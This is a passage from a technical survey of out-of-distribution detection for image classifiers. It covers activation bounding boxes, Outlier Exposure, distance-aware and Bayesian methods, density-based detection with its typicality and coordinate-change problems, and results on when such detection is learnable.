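ARTMAP-FD drew boxes around its training measurements in the 1990s, and Henzinger and colleagues apply the same idea to a network's inner layers. Their monitor runs the training examples of a category through the network and records the smallest and largest value of each unit in a chosen layer. In their small example, five examples of one category produce the values

(0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

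The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first unit and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigns a new input with values of 0.10 and 0.30 to this category, the monitor rejects it because 0.10 is outside the first unit's range.

A box accepts any combination of individually normal values, including combinations that never occurred together. In a layer with 512 units, the corners of the box are more than 22 times as far from its centre as the middle of each side. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this empty space by dividing each category into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. Their method can also check several layers and accept an input only if it falls inside one of the category's boxes in every layer. On handwritten digits, checking several layers raised more warnings, most of them correct.

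The monitor never rejects an example that it used to build the boxes, but new familiar inputs can fall just outside. Widening the boxes prevents some of these false alarms and lets more unfamiliar inputs in. The sensor shows the exchange. A box for "high" that covers readings from −2 to 4 has its centre at 1, and the table gives the effect of changing its width:

| Change in width | Upper end of "high" | High objects rejected | New objects around 3 accepted |
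|---|---|---|---|
| −50% | 2.5 | 6.7% | 31% |
| −20% | 3.4 | 0.8% | 66% |
| none | 4.0 | 0.1% | 84% |
| +10% | 4.3 | 0.05% | 90% |
| +50% | 5.5 | 0.0003% | 99% |

Widening the original box by a tenth prevents about one false alarm per thousand high objects and admits another 6 percent of the new ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common the new objects are. Henzinger and colleagues found that widening by 9 percent was enough to remove all false alarms for a network trained on five of the ten digits. The boxes for German traffic signs had not settled with fewer than 1,000 training pictures per category, and the researchers widened those boxes by 10 percent from the start.

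### Counting how many limits an input breaks

A strict box becomes impractical when there are many units and small clusters. If a cluster has n examples, a new example from the same source has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside a given unit's recorded range. With 512 units and 5,000 examples, it falls outside 0.2 ranges on average. With 71 examples, the average is about 14, so a monitor that rejected an input for a single violation would reject almost every input.

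Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, therefore count the violations. For category k, their basic score is

A(x, k) = min over clusters of the number of values outside the cluster's box

Another version adds up how far the values lie outside. When the softmax probabilities p_k don't clearly favor one category, a score based on the top category alone may be misleading, so the method also computes a weighted average, Σ p_k · A(x, k). An input is suspicious if the result is high.

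The boxes cover the final features and several convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. For each filter, the method records the smallest and largest responses and the share of positions where the filter is active. The number of clusters in each category is about the square root of its number of training pictures, or 70 for CIFAR-10.

The table gives AUROC for ResNets on the standard far and near collections. The last row is the weighted count.

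| Score | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.760 |
| ODIN | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.799 | 0.895 | 0.748 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.694 | 0.587 | 0.743 | 0.554 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.824 | 0.802 | 0.902 | 0.711 |
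| Bounding boxes | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.800 | 0.951 | 0.786 |

The boxes do best on far inputs. On near inputs they have a clear advantage only on ImageNet, where SCALE, a method that rescales activations, did even better at 0.814. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the boxes had the best result on near inputs of the methods compared, 0.823. ODIN, which had a large advantage in 2017, did worse than plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10.

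The choice of layers partly explains the difference between near and far results. With the unweighted count, adding convolutional layers to the last features raised the far AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.835 to 0.880 but lowered the near AUROC from 0.796 to 0.775. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which differ much more between collections than between related categories in similar photographs.

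Boxes can also bound the set of accepted inputs, which OpenMax cannot do. Yahiaoui and colleagues prove this for fully connected ReLU networks, provided that the monitor records each unit's value before the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and that the first layer loses no information about the input. In the small network, these values are x and x − 1, so limits on them also limit x, and the monitor would reject −1,000,000. The guarantee requires strict limits in the first layer. A monitor that allows some violations, or that uses boxes only in later layers, may still accept an unbounded set of inputs.

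### Confident inputs close to a known category

Aircraft variants and bird species outside the training set often pass all of these tests with high confidence. Chen and colleagues designed a detector for such inputs, called EGUR-A, which checks whether the predicted category has enough evidence of its own. It makes four comparisons in feature space:

- how far the input is from the nearest training examples of the predicted category
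- how that distance compares with the distance to the closest competing category
- what share of the input's nearest neighbours belong to the predicted category
- how much closer the predicted category's average is than the next one

Each comparison gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the weakest determines the local risk, so a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. A residual measures how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training features. The total risk is

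r = α · local risk + (1 − α) · residual risk

and the detector accepts the input if r is below a threshold set on familiar data.

The comparison used features from DINOv2, and every method's threshold was set to reject the same share of familiar pictures. The ImageNet test had 500 known categories and 980 difficult unknown ones. ViM is a score that combines the logits with a similar residual. Below the first row, the table gives the share of unknown pictures that a method accepted, out of those with a softmax confidence of at least 0.9:

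| | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pictures rejected by every method | 41.1% | 69.8% | 23.8% |
| Softmax confidence | 26.1% | 32.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy | 33.3% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| Energy with ReAct clipping | 33.5% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| ViM | 24.6% | 9.7% | 36.0% |
| EGUR-A | 19.8% | 7.1% | 33.6% |

Clipping made practically no difference to energy here. EGUR-A had the lowest figure on all three collections, but at the threshold used for aircraft, the system accepted and correctly labelled only 27 percent of the pictures of known aircraft. ViM accepted slightly fewer unknown aircraft overall (7.8 percent, against 8.8 percent for EGUR-A), so EGUR-A's advantage on aircraft is limited to the unknown ones that the network classifies confidently. On ImageNet, a simple combination of softmax confidence and the residual did better than EGUR-A, with 32.3 percent.

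The weight α comes from a rule that uses only known pictures, but the rule includes a fixed correction of 0.2 towards the residual. Chen and colleagues justify the correction partly by its effect on the unknown aircraft, where the figure would have been 11.0 percent without it and was 7.1 percent with it. The aircraft result therefore depends more on the test data than the description of the rule suggests. They also tried the rule on a separate collection of cars, where it gave the best of the five weights they compared.

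## Training a network to keep its regions narrow

A score added after training can use only the features that training produced, while a change to the training can alter both the features and the confidence. The most direct way to keep the regions narrow is to train the network to assign low confidence to inputs that belong to no category.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues, who proved that the confidence of ReLU networks approaches 1 far from the training data, also tested two training methods against it. In the simpler one, CEDA, half of the training images are noise. If p_k is the softmax probability of category k, the network minimises

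average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of log max_k p_k(z)

where x is a familiar image with label y, z is a noise image, and λ sets the weight of the noise. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when every category has the same probability. To make the noise, Hein and colleagues shuffled the pixels of training images or drew random values, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast.

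CEDA lowers confidence on the noise images it samples, but a confident region may survive between them. ACET therefore searches around each noise image for the version that gets the highest confidence, and trains on that version. Its second term is

λ · average of [max over u of log max_k p_k(u)]

where no pixel value of u differs from z by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search takes 40 gradient steps per noise image, so ACET needs far more computation than CEDA. The table gives the mean confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Adversarial noise" is noise that a longer search of the same kind has altered to raise the confidence.

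| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

With ten categories, the lowest possible confidence is 0.100. A network trained with ACET reached it on noise and nearly reached it on adversarial noise. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.44 percent, compared with 8.87 percent for ordinary training.

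Confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures did not change, and the AUROC for detecting them went from 0.856 to 0.852. A network can learn to recognise noise by its lack of edges and shapes, but photographs of new objects have both. ACET therefore removed a large volume from the decision regions but left the part that contains photographs unchanged. For a network trained on digits, mean confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 0.821 to 0.752, while mean confidence on clothing fell from 0.654 to 0.239.

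### Training on real pictures

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced the noise with a large collection of real pictures. For a classifier with K categories, Outlier Exposure minimises

average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(z)]

where z is now a picture from outside the known categories. The second term is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and a uniform distribution. It grows without limit as the confidence in one category approaches 1, so very confident answers to outliers get the largest penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images.

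Their outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after they had removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. They reported FPR95 in its other sense, as the share of familiar pictures that the detector wrongly rejects (false alarms). With softmax confidence as the score, the results were:

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | False alarms before | False alarms after |
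|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 69.3% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 800 other ImageNet categories | 67.3% | 11.6% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Real outliers helped with CIFAR-100 pictures where noise had not, probably because the web collection contains similar objects in a similar style. But the gain on near inputs ranges from very large to none. The Tiny ImageNet result may also be partly due to a shortcut, such as a difference in how the familiar and outlier pictures were prepared. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar problem with text, where the detector was weaker unless they first made the outliers resemble the familiar sentences.

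The choice of outliers matters more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted familiar pictures as outliers, the network memorised the distortion and became no better at detecting anything else. Performance rose as they increased the number of outlier categories from 10 to 30, then barely changed. It also barely fell when they cut the web collection to 50,000 pictures. The outliers did not have to look like the test inputs. A network trained on house numbers, with natural pictures as outliers, became better at rejecting emojis and photographed letters.

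The method takes little extra training if a suitable collection of outliers exists. Ten further passes through the CIFAR-10 training data were enough, and raised the error rate from 5.16 to 5.27 percent. A network trained with outliers from the start had an error rate of 4.26 percent and detected outliers better, but took longer to train.

### When the outliers resemble known categories

In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) report that Outlier Exposure can do worse than ordinary training on harder tests. They treated the training method and the familiarity score as two stages and tested them in combination. One training method adds an extra category for outliers and fills it with real pictures, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used fooling images. One score, PostMax, divides the logits by the magnitude of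 the feature vector and converts the largest result into a probability that the input is familiar.

The table gives the area under the open-set classification curve, which counts a familiar picture only if the system accepts it and labels it correctly. In the harder ImageNet tests, the outliers used for training are more similar to the known categories.

| Test | Score | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | Extra category |
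|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 50 outlier categories | Softmax | 90.4 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| ImageNet, easy | Softmax | 75.6 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet, medium | Softmax | 64.9 | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet, medium | PostMax | 68.8 | 67.9 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet, hard | Softmax | 78.1 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet, hard | PostMax | 78.9 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Outlier Exposure gained almost six points on CIFAR but lost nearly two on the hard ImageNet test with PostMax. On the hard test, it still separated known from unknown pictures slightly better by softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.864. It lost points because accuracy in labelling the known categories fell from 85.7 to 84.6 percent. The small ImageNet differences should be treated with caution, because the paper reports variation between runs only for CIFAR.

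Van den Bergh and colleagues trace the damage to the magnitude of the feature vector. Equal probabilities require equal logits, and the simplest way to get them is to shrink all the features towards zero. If an outlier looks like a known category, training shrinks that category's features too. They call this "magnitude collapse". It particularly harms scores like PostMax, which depend on feature magnitude.

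They reproduced the effect with handwriting. The network learned the ten digits, with the letters "a" to "m" as outliers. These included "i" and "l", which often looked exactly like the digit 1 when handwritten. After Outlier Exposure, the system accepted and correctly labelled between 66 and 87 percent of the 1s, depending on the score, compared with at least 94 percent after ordinary training. For digits other than 1 and 9, the figure stayed above 96 percent.

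An extra category discourages the collapse because the network must now be confident that an outlier is an outlier. That takes a large gap between logits, and therefore long features. With C output categories, the probability of category c exceeds 1 − ε whenever

‖z‖ > [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1)] / δ

where ‖z‖ is the length of the features and δ is the gap between the two largest logits per unit of length. For 101 categories, a confidence of 0.99 and δ = 0.5, a length of 18.4 is enough.

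With the extra category, the system still accepted and correctly labelled only 67 to 95 percent of the 1s, depending on the score. No training method can separate a 1 from an "l" if the two look identical.

Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018 that a separate "reject" category worked less well than lowering confidence. The new results are consistent with theirs on small images, where the two approaches nearly tie, but show that CIFAR is a poor guide to which one will work on a larger problem with similar outliers.

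### Confidence that depends on distance

Another family of methods needs no outliers. It builds distance from the training data into the network's output.

DUQ, which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each category a centre in feature space. The membership of an input in category c is

exp(−‖W_c z − m_c‖² / (2σ²))

where z is the input's feature list, W_c is a learned table of weights, m_c is the centre, and σ sets the width. Membership is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at a distance of 3σ. Training treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, so the memberships do not have to sum to one, and an input far from every centre gets a low value for all of them. The centres follow a running average of their categories' features.

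Yes-or-no outputs are not enough to keep regions narrow without a measure of distance. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, give each category its own small ReLU network with a yes-or-no output. They argue that a network trained with softmax stops learning from a wrong category once that category's share of the probability is small, even if its logit is still high, while a yes-or-no output keeps learning from examples outside its category. This allows all the outputs to be low at once. But each output still depends on a logit that is linear within each polytope, so without a further correction it can approach 1 as the input moves along a ray.

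SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) changes the output layer instead. A Gaussian process predicts each logit from nearby training examples and also gives a variance v, which grows as the examples become more distant. With two categories and a mean logit gap m, the confidence is roughly

1 / (1 + exp(−m/√(1 + πv/8)))

for positive m. Far from all training features, m returns to zero and v to its starting value, so the confidence falls to 0.5.

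*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU) keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits a normal distribution to the features of each category and uses their combined density as the familiarity score. The softmax probabilities then indicate whether an input is ambiguous between known categories, and the density indicates whether it is unfamiliar.

All three measure distance between features, so they fail when feature collapse occurs. For example, if the network ignores weight, they all treat the 500-kilogram object with a reading of 1 as a typical "high" object.

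DUQ therefore penalises the network during training if its output responds too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. SNGP and DDU use residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x, and apply spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch a difference. If g stretches differences by a factor of at most a, with a below 1, then two inputs at a distance D come out of the block at a distance between

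(1 − a)·D and (1 + a)·D

so the block cannot merge them. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten blocks with a = 0.5, the final distance can be anywhere between 0.001 and 58 times the original. It also doesn't cover layers that reduce the number of values, which most image networks have.

Even a network that perfectly preserved the distances between images would be preserving differences in their pixels, which are a poor measure of differences in meaning. A photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed may be no farther from the training pictures than a new photograph of a familiar breed. These methods are therefore better suited to catching inputs that differ visibly from all the training data.

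Each method needs only one pass through the network per input. DUQ's penalty slows training because it requires differentiating the network's gradients, and its separate weight tables use more memory as categories are added. Spectral normalisation adds a little work to each training step, and DDU's densities require one extra pass through the training data. A strong constraint can also reduce accuracy, since it prevents the network from ignoring differences that don't matter.

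### Uncertainty about the last layer's weights

A Bayesian method replaces each trained weight with a range of plausible values and averages the predictions over them. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* reports that treating only the last layer this way is enough to fix the overconfidence. The Laplace approximation, a common technique, fits a normal distribution around the weights of a finished network, so it needs neither retraining nor outliers. But the distribution can be large, since a last layer with 512 features and ten categories has 5,120 weights, and a full table of how they vary together has about 26 million entries.

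The fix limits the confidence but does not make it fall to uniform. Far along a ray, the average settles at the share of plausible weight sets that favour a category, as it did for the five networks with an extreme blood value. With two categories, if the slope of the logit gap has mean μ and standard deviation s, the limit is

Φ(μ/s)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below the given number. The limit is 0.84 if the mean is one standard deviation above zero, 0.98 for two and 0.999 for three.

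On the low-and-high sensor the true slope is 2. Suppose a designer estimates it correctly from n training objects, with no prior preference for any value. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of n, and the limit rises:

| Training objects | Standard deviation of the slope | Limit on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.9999999 |

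With 100 objects the limit is practically useless, because that many examples leave no real doubt that the slope is positive. The method accounts only for uncertainty in the slope and assumes that the straight line continues. A deep network can do better in directions its training features hardly covered, because the weights there remain uncertain.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, note that Bayesian ReLU networks can still be overconfident far from the training data. The variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the logit. They add infinitely many ReLU features in the form of a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The ratio μ/s of the logit's mean to its standard deviation then falls in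 proportion to one over the square root of the distance, and the confidence tends to 0.5. The fall can be slow. If the added variance dominates and the ratio is 5 at a distance of 10, the confidence there is 0.9999997, and it is still 0.69 at a distance of 1,000. The extension can be applied to an already trained network with little extra computation, and it leaves predictions near the data unaffected.

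### Measuring the length of the output

Hyperspherical confidence mapping, from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, gets an uncertainty score from a single pass and also needs no outliers. The network predicts a magnitude R and a direction d, and its answer is R·d. For a picture of a cat in a cat-and-dog task, the correct values are R = 1 and d = (1, 0), so the correct direction always has length 1. The score is

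u = R · |‖d‖ − 1|

Training uses squared error, so if a picture is equally likely to be either animal, the best prediction for d is the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and gives a score of 0.29.

Every correct direction has length 1, so a predicted direction of length 0.71 must be at least 0.29 away from the correct one. A high score therefore implies a large error, provided that the magnitude is nearly right. However, the error can also be large when the score is low, because a network that outputs exactly (1, 0) for a bird gets a score of zero.

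Mixup trains a network on blended pairs of pictures and their labels. Choi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six collections of unfamiliar pictures.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 37.2% |
| Hyperspherical mapping | 0.85 | 69.4% |
| Hyperspherical mapping with mixup | 0.90 | 42.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 31.2% |

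Mixup helps because a blend of two categories has a target shorter than 1, which trains the network to produce high scores. Even with mixup, the method beat softmax confidence only on AUROC. Nearest neighbours also improved with mixup, to about 0.93. The new score's main advantage is speed, since it takes 0.19 milliseconds per picture and nearest neighbours takes 0.51 or more.

In a test on two interlocking crescents, scores were highest along the boundary between the categories and fell with distance from it, which is the pattern of ambiguity rejection. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't separate ambiguity from novelty, and that it depends on the training settings. The score was more informative when the network predicted continuous quantities. In a task that estimated depth from photographs, it tracked errors better than three other methods did, although the depth predictions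 themselves were less accurate.

### Proving that confidence is low

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a classifier with two density models, one for familiar data and one for other data. Let p(x|in) and p(x|out) be the two densities, and let λ be how common other data is relative to familiar data. If the input is familiar, the classifier's probability q_k(x) applies. If not, each of the K categories gets 1/K. Bayes' theorem then gives

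p_k(x) = [q_k(x) · p(x|in) + (λ/K) · p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out)]

Write r for p(x|in) / (λ · p(x|out)). Since q_k(x) is at most 1,

p_k(x) ≤ (r + 1/K) / (r + 1) ≤ (1/K) · (1 + (K − 1) · r)

The confidence must therefore approach 1/K wherever r approaches zero, however confident the classifier is.

To make r approach zero far away, both densities are sums of Gaussians, bell-shaped curves that fall off in every direction. Take one Gaussian of width σ for familiar data and one of width θ for other data, with the same centre. At a distance d from it, r is proportional to

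exp(−(d²/2) · (1/σ² − 1/θ²))

which vanishes with distance if θ is larger than σ. Meinke and Hein prove the same for sums of many Gaussians with different centres, as long as every Gaussian for other data is wider than every one for familiar data. Their training enforces this by keeping the former at least twice as wide as the widest of the latter.

On the sensor, let the other data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and let λ be 1:

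| Reading | Ordinary confidence in "high" | Confidence with the densities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.501 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.500 |

The network still labels a reading of 10 "high", but with the lowest possible confidence. A threshold can now reject it, although the same threshold also rejects ambiguous readings near zero.

The densities also limit the confidence across a whole ball of inputs. Compared with the middle of a ball of radius R, any point in the ball is at most R closer to a familiar centre and at most R farther from a centre of the other data. Using these two extremes gives an upper bound on r. For every reading between 5 and 7, the confidence is therefore at most 0.502.

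Meinke and Hein tested the guarantee on 200 images of random noise. For each image, they found the largest surrounding ball in which their method's confidence was provably at most 1.1 times uniform, or 11 percent for ten categories. They then searched each ball for an image that other methods would score as more familiar than a typical real one. On CIFAR-10, the search always succeeded against ordinary training, Outlier Exposure and the Mahalanobis score. Against ACET, it never succeeded on CIFAR-10 but succeeded in 3.5 percent of the balls on CIFAR-100. ACET also provides no provable limit on confidence.

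The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs close to the training data, where r is not small. Distance here is the difference in pixel values, rescaled by how they vary in the training data, so a photograph of a new object can easily lie within the familiar range. On CIFAR-100 pictures, the network trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.873 for ordinary training and 0.953 for Outlier Exposure, which used the same outliers but has no guarantee. The improvement on near inputs therefore seems to come from the outliers rather than the guarantee.

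The error rate rose from 5.6 to 5.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3 to 25.9 percent on CIFAR-100. The method adds little computation per picture, since each density has only 100 Gaussians. It needs a collection of other data, for which Meinke and Hein also used 80 Million Tiny Images. The proof holds for any such collection if the widths meet the condition, but the choice of collection affects how far from the familiar examples the confidence begins to fall.

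## Can the edge of the familiar be learned from familiar data alone?

Meinke and Hein's guarantee relies on a second density model, which they fitted to a collection of other data. In 1994, Bishop proposed a method that uses only familiar data. The designer fits a density model to the training inputs, and the system rejects any input whose density is below a threshold. This works on the low-and-high sensor, where a reading of 10 has a density of about 10⁻¹⁸, but it can fail badly on images.

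### House numbers with a higher density than the training pictures

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018) tested the proposal with Glow, a network that turns each picture into numbers resembling random noise. The transformation is reversible, so Glow can compute an exact density for any picture. The researchers measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the density, then divided by the number of values in the picture, so a lower figure means a higher density.

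| Glow trained on | Test pictures | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 pictures | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | A single colour | 0.59 |
| Clothing | New clothing | 2.96 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the gap between the first two rows is about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore has a density roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 picture, so a threshold that rejects low densities would accept the house number.

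Two other kinds of density model gave the same result, and so did an average of five Glow networks. Models trained on faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers a higher density than their own training pictures. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that house numbers vary less. If two collections have the same average picture, the difference between their average log densities is roughly

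½ · Tr[H · (Σ_other − Σ_train)]

where H measures how the log density curves around the average picture, each Σ describes how much the pixel values vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The log density curves downwards, so the collection with less variation gets the higher density. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The approximation is crude, and they derived it only for a simplified Glow, but it correctly predicted that moving pixel values towards mid-grey would raise a picture's density.

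Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the problem by showing a density model outliers during training, but their method no longer uses familiar data alone.

### Typicality

The same thing happens with 3,072 independent normal values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But r² is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072), or about 78. Samples therefore lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, and 95 percent of them are between 54.0 and 56.8 away.

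The density at the origin is e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷, times that of a typical sample. Samples still practically never fall near the origin, because the volume within a distance r grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷², so nearly all of the volume is far from it. A density threshold accepts the whole ball, including the middle, where samples almost never fall. If a second collection has the same mean but a variance of 0.9 instead of 1, its average log density is higher by ½ × 3,072 × 0.1, or about 154, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10⁶⁶ in density.

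A typicality test therefore rejects inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the definition for a group of N inputs:

|H + (1/N) · Σ log p(xₙ)| ≤ ε

Here H is the distribution's entropy, the average of −log p, and ε is the tolerance. For a single input from the normal distribution above, the condition becomes |r² − 3,072| ≤ 2ε. With ε = 77, the test accepts about 95 percent of samples and rejects the origin.

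The test still reduces each input to one number. An input whose first value is 55.4 and whose other values are all 0 has the average log density, so it passes, even though a first value 55 standard deviations from the mean would practically never occur. Li and colleagues add that different notions of typicality can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

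### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density would be an unreliable guide even if a model estimated it perfectly. An engineer can store the same photograph as pixel values or in a compressed format, and whether it is an anomaly should not depend on that choice. Density does depend on it. If z = f(x) is a reversible change of coordinates for a single measurement, then

density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|

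so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density.

Suppose that the sensor reports the logarithm of a signal's strength, and an engineer converts each reading x to the strength itself, e^x. For "high" objects, whose readings centre on 1, the densities are:

| Reading | Density of the reading | Strength | Density of the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.054 | 0.37 | 0.147 |
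| 1 | 0.40 | 2.72 | 0.147 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.39 | 0.033 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the system rejects the object at −1 and accepts the one at 2 before the conversion. Afterwards it accepts the first and rejects the second, although neither the objects nor how often they occur has changed.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any positive density and practically any ranking of inputs, some continuous, reversible change of coordinates gives the inputs densities in that order. This change only has to stretch or compress one coordinate. If each input consists of two or more measurements, another such change can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a network to produce normally distributed features therefore does not by itself make low density a sign of anomaly.

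They also gave an example using pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a range of colours a thousand times smaller than the black ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so a density threshold would reject only the dark grey pixels, even though most people would pick out the white ones as the anomalies.

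Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers don't choose coordinates to defeat a detector, but point out that cameras and image processing transform pictures in ways that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. A designer could instead measure density in features that reflect what a picture shows. This may well work better, but the designer then needs a reason to believe that those features, and the scale they are measured on, suit the anomalies that will turn up.

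A better reply is to compare two densities:

density under familiar data / density under a reference distribution

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same |f′(x)|, which cancels in their ratio. The "neither" category, with its even spread of readings, was such a reference distribution, so its edge at 4.9 marks the same object whether the sensor records x or e^x. A threshold on density alone amounts to assuming an even spread in whatever coordinates the engineer uses. Other reference distributions include a blurred version of the familiar one and a broader collection that contains it. Each is an explicit guess about where anomalies come from.

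Li and colleagues derive the same ratio from Bayes' theorem and show that a density model that fits familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In their example, familiar readings centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, both with a variance of 1. A model that fits the familiar readings perfectly has an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit those readings badly but raises its AUROC to 0.92, because its density then only falls as readings increase. They also found that making a density model of ResNet-50 features fit ImageNet less well steadily improved detection.

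*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) attributes the house-number result to estimation errors. If no picture could come from both collections, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every house number a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the collections are separate in this way, since even the slightest normally distributed noise makes every picture possible under both. But they say the two papers agree that no test can be guaranteed to do better than chance without some assumption about the unfamiliar source.

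### When detection is learnable

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked which assumptions would be enough. In their setting, an algorithm receives n labelled familiar examples. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar source that the algorithm has never seen, and its error is

R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

R_in is the error on familiar inputs, including wrong rejections, and R_out is the error from accepting unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues consider a set of possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sources. They call detection learnable for that set if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

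Detection is not learnable if the set contains every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources, because the sources in some pairs overlap. In the extreme case, both sources produce exactly the same inputs. If α is the share of inputs that come from the unfamiliar source, accepting everything gives an error of α and rejecting everything gives an error of 1 − α. It is therefore better to accept if α is 1 percent and to reject if it is 99 percent, but the familiar examples are the same in both cases and contain no information about α. Partial overlap causes the same problem for the inputs that both sources share.

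Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the available classifiers have limited flexibility and can accept infinitely many inputs, as networks of a fixed size normally can. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC. AUROC depends on neither α nor a threshold, so a poorly chosen threshold cannot fully explain the problem.

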